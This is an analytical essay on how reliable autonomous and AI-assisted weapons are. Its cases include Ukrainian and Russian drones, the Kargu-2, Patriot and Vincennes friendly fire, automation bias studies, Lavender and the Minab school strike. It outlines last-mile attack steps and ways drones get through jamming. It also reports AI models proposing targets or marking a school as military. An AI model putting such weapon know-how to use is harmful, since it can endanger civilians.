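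The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which were written for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare or absent. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and in Ukraine it lost communications and range, and its reputation suffered. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a successor that resists jamming.

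Last-mile guidance is the usual answer for attack drones. With a widely used system called VGI-9, an attack goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area and watches a display of the radio signal's strength relative to noise.
2. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone.
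3. The pilot finds a target in the video, confirms it and locks on.
4. The onboard computer follows the chosen point in the picture and steers the drone into it. The pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

If jamming covers a 300-metre radius around the target vehicle, a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses contact with its pilot for the last 15 seconds. If the pilot locks on from a kilometre away, 50 seconds pass between the human choice and the explosion, and somebody may walk up to the vehicle in that time.

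The method fails when jamming cuts the pilot's video before the drone is close enough for the pilot to recognise the target. The attacker can then give up, use a fibre-optic cable or another link that jammers cannot disrupt, or let software choose the target.

Jamming is a weaker reason to let a drone choose its own target when the target cannot move, because the drone can find a known building by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the terrain. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones navigate this way through a strip of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, although the final approach of one of them, the Lyutyi, was still mainly manual when CSIS described it. Attackers have the strongest reason to let the drone choose when the target moves, or when they want to hit a particular object at a site but cannot give its exact position beforehand.

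Armed forces also want to protect drone operators. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* reports that Russia formed a unit, Rubicon, to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said the goal was for an operator to control a drone from any city in the country, with autonomy to follow eventually. Long-distance control would keep operators safe without autonomy, but it needs a communications link, which can be jammed.

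### Hit rates with and without last-mile guidance

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20% to 70–80%. A fighter who kept statistics on his unit's piloted drones in Ukraine gives a comparison in War on the Rocks, an online military affairs magazine.

| Source | What the figure covers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, operators at the front | Most missions with small, cheap piloted drones | 10–15% |
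| CSIS, operators at the front | Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| CSIS, military and company interviewees | Attacks without autonomous navigation | 10–20% |
| CSIS, military and company interviewees | Attacks with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |
| War on the Rocks | One unit's piloted drones, sorties flown | 43% |
| War on the Rocks | The same unit, including missions it had to decline | 20–30% |

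Bondar's 70–80% figure comes from interviews rather than a trial. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on it. They know the drones well, but some work for companies that sell guidance systems, and they may agree on the figure because they heard it from one another.

The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS puts the increase in success at three to four times, but going from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second would be a fivefold increase. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the same guidance would make success only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. This suggests that units with inexperienced pilots gain much of the benefit, which fits Bondar's report that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day.

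The fighter's success rate falls from 43% to between 20% and 30% once he includes missions that his unit had to refuse because of weather, technical faults or jamming. The figures for guided drones could also depend on what is counted. If 40 drones in 100 are lost before their pilots can lock on, and 75% of the other 60 hit, the success rate is 75% per lock but 45% per launch. Bondar does not say which rate the interviewees meant.

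They may also have meant different things by success. The fighter counted a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly and exploded properly. Operators of guided drones told CSIS they expected a hit within a "reasonable" radius, meaning the drone will probably strike the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point.

A large improvement is still plausible, because the guidance removes a known cause of failure. CSIS says units can often achieve with one or two guided drones what used to take eight or nine. At a success rate of 15%, a unit needs an average of 6.7 drones per hit, and at 75% it needs 1.3, so the claims about success rates and drone numbers are fairly consistent. But both probably come from the same people, so neither independently confirms the other. The record was also short, as Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024,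 about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

Fewer misses could benefit civilians. A 15% success rate means between five and six failed drones for every hit, and a 75% rate means one for every three hits. Some failed drones crash harmlessly in fields, but others may come down near people. No one has published figures on where they land. But an army that needs fewer drones per target can also attack more targets.

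None of these rates measures whether software can choose a target, because a human had already chosen it. CSIS reports that in combat, software identifies targets from about 1 kilometre away on average and from up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, but has difficulty with poor visibility and dense towns. Bondar says both that decoys such as inflatable tanks confuse recognition algorithms and that AI helps to expose them. Both may be true of different programs at different times, since developers keep retraining the software, but there are no error rates to check this.

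Many drones already carry the equipment they would need to select their own targets. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its software on publicly available data to recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. The minivan category covers both military and civilian vehicles. ZIR aims to build a drone that searches a zone and attacks what it finds. Another company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for about $50 to $100 and plans to reach full autonomy in five stages.

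### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The fullest account is Kramer's investigation for The New York Times, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. People had programmed it to fly to that particular station. According to Ukrainian commanders and drone experts, software was then to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. As the drone approached the station, it crashed into a wall and exploded. According to The Insider, it had failed to get round a building close to the station.

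The planners therefore chose the place and the kind of object, and left the drone to choose the individual object. They delegated less than they would have by sending a weapon to search a whole district. But unlike with last-mile guidance, no person saw the station on the day and confirmed a target. The drone had no radio, so no one could call off the attack when people appeared.

Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others that fell on the city. *NYT*, a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, lists their evidence.

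| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator | Ukrainian investigators | No pilot steered them by radio |
| The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted | Ukrainian officials and experts | The same |
| The drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer | Reporters photographed it in two other drones, and Nvidia identified it | They could run recognition software on board |
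| The computer held pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | The drone navigated by landmarks |
| The code included types of object to recognise and attack | Ukrainian officials | The software was meant to select the target |

The missing antennas and radio silence rule out a pilot on a radio link, but they do not prove that software selected the target. Kramer notes that some earlier drones flew to coordinates people had entered before launch, and such a drone needs no antenna either. The computer does not prove it either, because a drone can use the same computer just to navigate, though Bondar told Kramer that it was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The Insider reports that Ukraine's military intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile.

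The strongest evidence is the code, which investigators could read because the computer's data was not encrypted. Only Ukrainian officials have described the code publicly, and there is some doubt about which drone it came from. Kramer and Meduza link the readable computer to the July attack, whereas The Insider describes computers in the wreckage of other drones. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones, both of which had failed to explode. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

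The Ukrainian account is probably broadly right. The hardware suits the purpose, a company with no obvious reason to help Ukraine's case identified it, and similar wrecks had been found before the July attack. But the drone crashed before it could attack a tank, so the flight doesn't show how well the recognition software worked. It may have identified the tanks correctly, identified something else or not yet identified anything.

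Retellings have made the drone sound more independent than it was. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the drone independently selected and struck a petrol station. According to Kramer, people selected the station and the drone failed to hit it. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Bondar made the narrower claim that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians.

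### What better reliability would have changed

The deaths occurred at least partly because people sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city and the drone then failed to avoid a building.

Engineers could work on the drone's ability to avoid obstacles. With better obstacle avoidance, the drone might have missed the wall, and the three people might have lived. But it would then have flown on to the propane tanks, which Ukrainian officials describe as a civilian object, and the explosion could have killed anyone nearby, perhaps more people than the crash did. More accurate recognition would also have made the drone better at attacking the tanks, by helping it find them.

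Everyone at the station would have been protected only if the people behind the attack had decided differently. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres, and that nobody knew why it chose such targets for its trials. Such attacks do not require autonomy. Militarnyi's *Enemy FPV Drone Attacks Civilian Facility in Zaporizhzhia* reports that a drone hit the gas module of another petrol station in the city in April 2025, more than a year earlier.

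The danger to civilians was also fairly predictable, even though nobody could have said which wall the drone would hit. Anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in an inhabited city can foresee that people nearby may die.

The crash would be more troubling if the same drone had been used in a lawful attack. Suppose its users had sent it to a fuel depot that supplied only tanks, with flats across the road. They would have chosen a military target and perhaps judged the expected harm to civilians acceptable. If the drone then hit the flats because it could not get round a building, the navigation failure would have caused all the civilian deaths. A more reliable drone would save lives in such an attack, and a commander would need to know how often the drone crashes among buildings before judging the attack.

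The software's training may also matter. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the developers had trained it in virtual reality to track specific objects. Training on simulated pictures alone often works less well, but a propane tank has a fairly standard shape and should be fairly easy to simulate. It is not known whether the developers also simulated the buildings around a station.

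Some experts think the law should one day require weapons to have AI. They argue that a weapon with a camera can assess the scene before it strikes, even if imperfectly, whereas an artillery shell has no information about what is below it. The argument depends on what developers program the weapon to do with the picture. A drone that looked for people near the tanks and turned away if it found any would be safer than a shell. Ukrainian officials told reporters about code for recognising things to attack, but did not mention any check for bystanders.

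### Russian and Ukrainian trials

The July strike was part of a longer series of Russian trials of autonomous drones, which Ukraine says have taken place in waves in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukrainian forces had already found the same Nvidia computer in other models, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. One was the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence said could fly and select targets autonomously. It navigates by comparing live pictures with stored photographs of the ground, probably because Ukraine had made satellite navigation unreliable for Russian weapons. Air defence units intercepted another of these models, the MS001, in the Sumy region.

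Three days after the July strike, Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) described how Ukrainian interceptor drones had brought down an AI-guided Molniya. Since the interceptors found it, "can't be detected" presumably refers to radio detection equipment. A defender can no longer disable such a drone by cutting its radio link and has to hit it physically, which is harder and drops debris on whatever is underneath.

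Ukraine has tested comparable weapons. Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that the country had tried fully autonomous systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. Digital Trends reports that the targets were fuel storage sites and military equipment, and that Fedorov said the tests had killed no civilians. He is the best-placed witness to have spoken publicly, but he was also responsible for the programme. Ukraine cannot send investigators to Crimea, and the published accounts do not give the number of tests or explain how anyone checked for casualties.

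Software can recognise a storage tank in a fuel depot fairly easily because the tank is large, does not move, and has surroundings that can be photographed in advance. A drone's success against such targets would be weak evidence that it could tell soldiers from civilians.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report, made public on 10 June 2026, that Ukrainian forces tested drones in 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after being switched to a "Terminator mode". The article treats the claim as unconfirmed. If true, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. The drones' reliability can't be judged from the report, because nobody has said how many drones took part, how many failed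 or what else was in the area.

The test reportedly took place in the middle of 2024. Bondar's 2025 study found that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that people still made the decisions to attack. Stepanenko (2025) reached a similar view that June in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, written for the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research body. Both could be right about the war in general, since a trial is not regular use. But if the test happened, it stayed out of public view for about two years, while researchers were interviewing the people most likely to know about it.

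Public descriptions can also exaggerate autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and drones but no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled all the machines remotely.

Ukrainian leaders want to keep pursuing such weapons. In June 2026, Fedorov, then defence minister, described cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them as the next step in the war, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. He expected Russia to eventually counter Ukraine's current medium-range strikes, and thought Ukraine would then need something new. In this kind of competition, the side that fields a weapon first gains an advantage, and extensive testing delays fielding.

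### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Years before these trials, a small Turkish quadcopter called the Kargu-2 became famous as possibly the first machine to hunt people on its own. It carries an explosive and dives into its target. In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government, armed with weapons from Turkey, began an offensive against fighters loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described the offensive in a report on violations of the arms embargo. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reprints the relevant paragraphs and a Verge article about the reaction.

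According to the Panel, combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons' users had programmed them to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Several news outlets tentatively concluded that robots had hunted down people on their own for the first time.

The Panel's wording supports a weaker claim. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft carried out any particular attack. A weapon that does not require a data link may still have had one at the time. The Panel's phrase "significant casualties" directly follows a mention of Pantsir air defence vehicles and seems to refer to them, though The Verge took it to mean Haftar's forces. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also finds that the Panel did not say for certain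 that such systems killed anyone.

Some accounts go further and claim that a malfunctioning Kargu-2 killed civilians in Libya. The report's paragraphs on the offensive describe attacks on one side's troops and equipment, and present the new weapons as highly effective. They mention neither a malfunction nor civilian victims of the weapon, so the report does not support listing the case as a reliability failure.

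The Panel was investigating who had sent weapons to Libya in breach of the embargo. Its table of violations lists the Kargu-2 as a loitering munition supplied by Turkey and identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. Investigators can establish a transfer just by showing that the weapon was in the country, but to establish that it selected a target, they would need to know which mode it was in during a particular attack.

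STM, the manufacturer, advertised the drone as having on-board machine learning that could respond to fixed or moving targets, including people. After the UN report, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*). Both statements could be true if the software recognises and follows a target but a person has to approve the attack. In that case, the Kargu-2 would be closer to a drone with last-mile guidance. But a manufacturer has reasons to advertise autonomy to buyers and to play it down under UN scrutiny.

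Specialists disagreed about what to infer from the report. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that the drone used machine learning to select targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could be used autonomously but saw no proof that it had been. He noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

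Kallenborn pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or software is choosing the target. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger than the evidence from Libya because a drone without an antenna cannot be controlled by radio, so investigators can rule out radio control from the wreckage alone.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Calculating a weapon's failure rate requires knowing how many times it was used and how often it failed. US Army investigators could do this after the Patriot accidents of 2003 because they had records of every engagement. Both numbers are missing for autonomous drones in Ukraine. Without them, nobody can tell from a fatal crash whether such crashes happen once in ten flights, which would be alarming, or once in 10,000, which might be better than the record of most weapons.

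The absence of reported failures is equally hard to interpret. If Ukraine carried out 20 tests in Crimea and none killed a civilian, the true share of such tests that would kill a civilian could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The actual number of tests is unknown and could be much lower or higher than 20.

The wreckage that investigators examine is also a biased sample, because an explosion may destroy a drone's computer, which can survive intact if the drone fails to explode. For example, if 70 of 100 drones explode, and investigators recover readable computers from 10% of those and 90% of the 30 duds, they will have 34 computers, 27 of them from duds. An analyst who treated those 34 as typical would estimate the share of duds at 79% instead of 30%.

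Where drones fall also distorts reporting of their failures. Russian drones fall in Ukrainian cities, where police, officials and foreign reporters can reach them within hours, while Ukrainian drones that fail in Crimea fall on territory Russia controls. Readers of the Western press will therefore learn more about the failures of Russian weapons, even if both sides' weapons fail equally often.

The errors most dangerous to civilians may also be the hardest to notice. A crash into a wall is an obvious failure, but if a drone mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one and destroys it, the wreck looks much like the result of a deliberate attack on the truck. An outsider would need the drone's data to tell whether the attack was a mistake. If the drone has no radio, it sends back no pictures, so its users may not know either and could count the attack as a success.

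## Human operators as a safeguard and as a comparison

Many people who worry about errors in targeting software want a person to approve each attack. How much this protects civilians depends on how many of the software's mistakes the person catches. In the earlier example of the town in clear weather, a reviewer who rejected 90% of the classifier's false alarms and none of the correct ones would raise the share of correct alarms from 49% to about 91%, while one who rejected only 30% of the false alarms would raise it to about 58%.

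People also attack the wrong targets when no software is involved. An autonomous weapon that makes mistakes could still be an improvement if soldiers make more mistakes doing the same job.

### Two allied aircraft and an airliner

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending to land in Kuwait when a US Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which reconstructed the decision to fire:

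1. The Patriot's computer compared the aircraft's flight path with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria covered many types of missile from around the world and were so broad that the descending jet met them.
2. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit.
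4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The crew believed what the screen showed and had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They also lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

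US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British junior defence minister, Ivor Caplin (2004), told Parliament that there was no single cause. Because the crew followed the procedures, there is reason to examine those procedures as well as the transponder.

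On 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). The software had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, and the crew did not expect the battery to fire because they did not know it was in automatic mode.

An Army general worried by his Patriot crews' "absolute trust in automation" asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how it had developed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the fullest public account. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as missiles, but developers had not fully fixed the fault and trainers had not taught crews about it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had strengthened the belief that it would not make this mistake. Crews practised rote drills, and the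 Army often gave key positions to inexperienced people. According to an Army briefing described in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that this largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq, where friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile. The board recommended more operator control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged caused damage.

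On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing along a civil air route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had also picked up a military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had left. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

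| Aircraft | What the system's data indicated | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile approaching, with no friendly reply | The same |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | A missile, and that the battery would not fire automatically |
| Iran Air airliner, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A fighter descending towards the ship |

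Operators might have saved the airliner by trusting the computer more and the Tornado by trusting it less, so a general instruction to trust or distrust the software can't prevent both kinds of accident. Operators need some way of telling when the software is likely to be wrong, such as knowledge of its past errors or information from a separate source.

Inquiries like these investigate disasters, so they do not show how many errors people catch. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American nuclear missiles was false. The analysts who used Maven in Ukraine must have rejected many false detections. Experiments can measure how often people catch errors, because the researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong.

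### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Its two forms are errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and responded to events in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

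The difference between 97% and 59% matters for any weapon meant to warn its operator about civilians. If no warning appears, the operator may stop looking and miss people they would have seen without the software.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants could change their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This implies that a short introductory course could make operators worse at catching errors if it gives them confidence in the software without teaching them how it fails.

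In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants several pictures, each with an enemy or civilian marking, then asked them to recall which marking each had carried and decide whether to fire. A robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

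The volunteers in these experiments were not responsible for anyone's life. Professionals may check more carefully, but they also follow wrong advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of decision aids, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. This effect was much smaller than in the simulated cockpit, so the size of automation bias seems to depend heavily on the task and the people. The Patriot crews were also professionals, and their training had increased their trust in the system.

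More accurate software can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. If 99% of a program's recommendations are correct, a reviewer who approves them all without looking will be right 99% of the time and may go through dozens of cases before reaching an error. The reviewer may never learn of that error, because an attack can destroy the evidence. A reviewer of less accurate software sees mistakes every day and has more reason to stay alert.

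### Target approval in Gaza

*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) argues that decision-support systems could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons, because they produce targets so quickly that human approval may amount to pressing a button. The best-known allegation of such cursory approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to list suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

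According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the list reportedly reached about 37,000 names, and Israeli intelligence sources described rules that tolerated significant civilian deaths in a strike on one senior militant. The journalist Yuval Abraham had published the main claims in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. After that, they said, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

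The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to independently verify that each target met the legal requirements. Outsiders cannot check either account without the records of individual decisions.

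If Abraham's sources are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Checking that a person was a man would have caught very few of those errors, unless many of the wrong names belonged to women. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours. The list was not a count of attacks, so the number of people killed because of a wrong name is unknown.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) describes Lavender's errors as a false positive rate of 10–20%. But the 10% in Abraham's report is the share of listed names that were wrong. Calculating a false positive rate would require knowing how many people who were not militants the software had assessed. If there were a million of them, 3,700 wrong names would be a false positive rate of only 0.37%.

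Even a person counted as correctly identified may not have been a lawful target. The sample was reportedly used to test whether people were connected to an armed group, but Hamas also ran a civilian government, so someone connected to it could still have been a civilian.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There is no evidence that the missiles selected the target themselves.

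The Pentagon has not published its investigation. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that the US government had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately. According to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, members of Congress said that the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had kept it. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest. Much of the public information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

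Their accounts agree that the underlying information was wrong. The site had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls and separate entrances around the school by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Others later reviewed the building without updating that database.

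The pace of the campaign left less time to find the mistake. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, although planners had presumably prepared many of them beforehand. Maven shortened work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the school.

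AI has not been shown to have helped cause the attack on the school. Officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence. But there is no evidence that the software malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Central Command's commander said people kept the final authority over attacks.

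Press accounts differ on what the software did. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets, though it helped identify points of interest. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. If Maven did recommend it, the software may only have passed on what people had left in the database.

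In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a different explanation from the one Bloomberg later published. Its sources were former military officials and others familiar with the operation, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since some people could have left a wrong entry in the database and others could then have failed to check it because they thought the software would. That failure to check would be an omission error caused by automation bias, like that of the students who missed events when their aid gave no alert.

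A human approver is a poor safeguard if they rely on the same faulty record as the software. In this case, the most useful evidence came from the 2019 analyst, who examined the site separately, but the people approving the target never received that evidence. Adding another program as a check may not be enough either. When researchers at the start-up Vals gave AI models satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, one model marked the school as a military target in 69% of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The test does not show that the military used any of those models in the strike.

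Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the attackers failed to take all feasible precautions because they used outdated intelligence. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had accomplished nothing for human rights. The attackers are legally responsible for verifying a target, whichever software they used.

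### How often people err without a machine's advice

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone crew working with analysts attacked a car in Kabul that they believed was carrying a bomb. They killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. Analysts had followed his car for about eight hours and mistook his errands for preparations for an attack.

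Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and communication failures. Mackiewicz lists it as an error by AI-assisted analysis, but Said publicly described people misreading what they saw. They watched live video for hours, while the Patriot crew had only a minute. The extra time did not help because they kept fitting new observations to their original belief.

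People made mistakes in the Patriot campaign too. The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

None of these cases gives an error rate. The casualty figures for drones in Ukraine are larger but no easier to interpret. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Pilots normally steered these drones by live video, so they often had a better view of their victims than an artillery crew would. A separate UN commission concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in the Kherson region.

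The UN figures show how many people human-piloted drones have harmed, but not how often their pilots make mistakes. A pilot who deliberately chases a cyclist, for example, has not misidentified the target. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how many drone attacks took place, or how often a pilot saw a civilian and turned away.

Object recognition is easier to score than decisions to attack. Human analysts outscored Maven in the Army's recognition tests, and Military Times reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in poor visibility and other bad conditions. But these tests do not measure whether a decision to attack was correct.

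### Whether machines could spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that autonomous weapons could behave better than soldiers. A soldier who sees a figure with a long object may fire at once out of fear of being shot. A machine does not need to protect its own life, so its designers can make it wait until the figure raises the object or the object is identified as something harmless, such as a broom. Machines also do not get tired, and they do not become angry when a comrade dies. Arkin also cites the Vincennes, whose crew interpreted contradictory data to fit what they expected, and argues that a machine need not do this.

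He supports the argument with a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians, for example by kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. The survey is evidence of how people behave under stress, but it does not show that a machine would recognise a civilian.

Software can make a mistake similar to the Vincennes error, though not because of stress. The robot-arm programs that reached for where an object usually stood, even after it was gone, were acting on a pattern from training instead of the scene in front of them.

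A machine's lack of emotion also removes some restraint. Although fear and anger cause atrocities, pity and guilt can prevent them. A soldier can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas the drone that Russia sent to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no capacity to refuse. Hehir argues that autonomous weapons cannot recognise surrender or the value of hesitation. A programmer could give a machine rules against certain attacks, but the commander who wants those attacks may also control the software.

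A more practical argument for autonomy is that an autonomous weapon could turn away if it detected people walking into the area, which an artillery shell cannot do. Suppose civilians unexpectedly enter the danger area in 10 of every 100 attacks on known military positions. Shells would endanger them in all 10 attacks, while a weapon with a camera that detected them 70% of the time and aborted would endanger them in 3.

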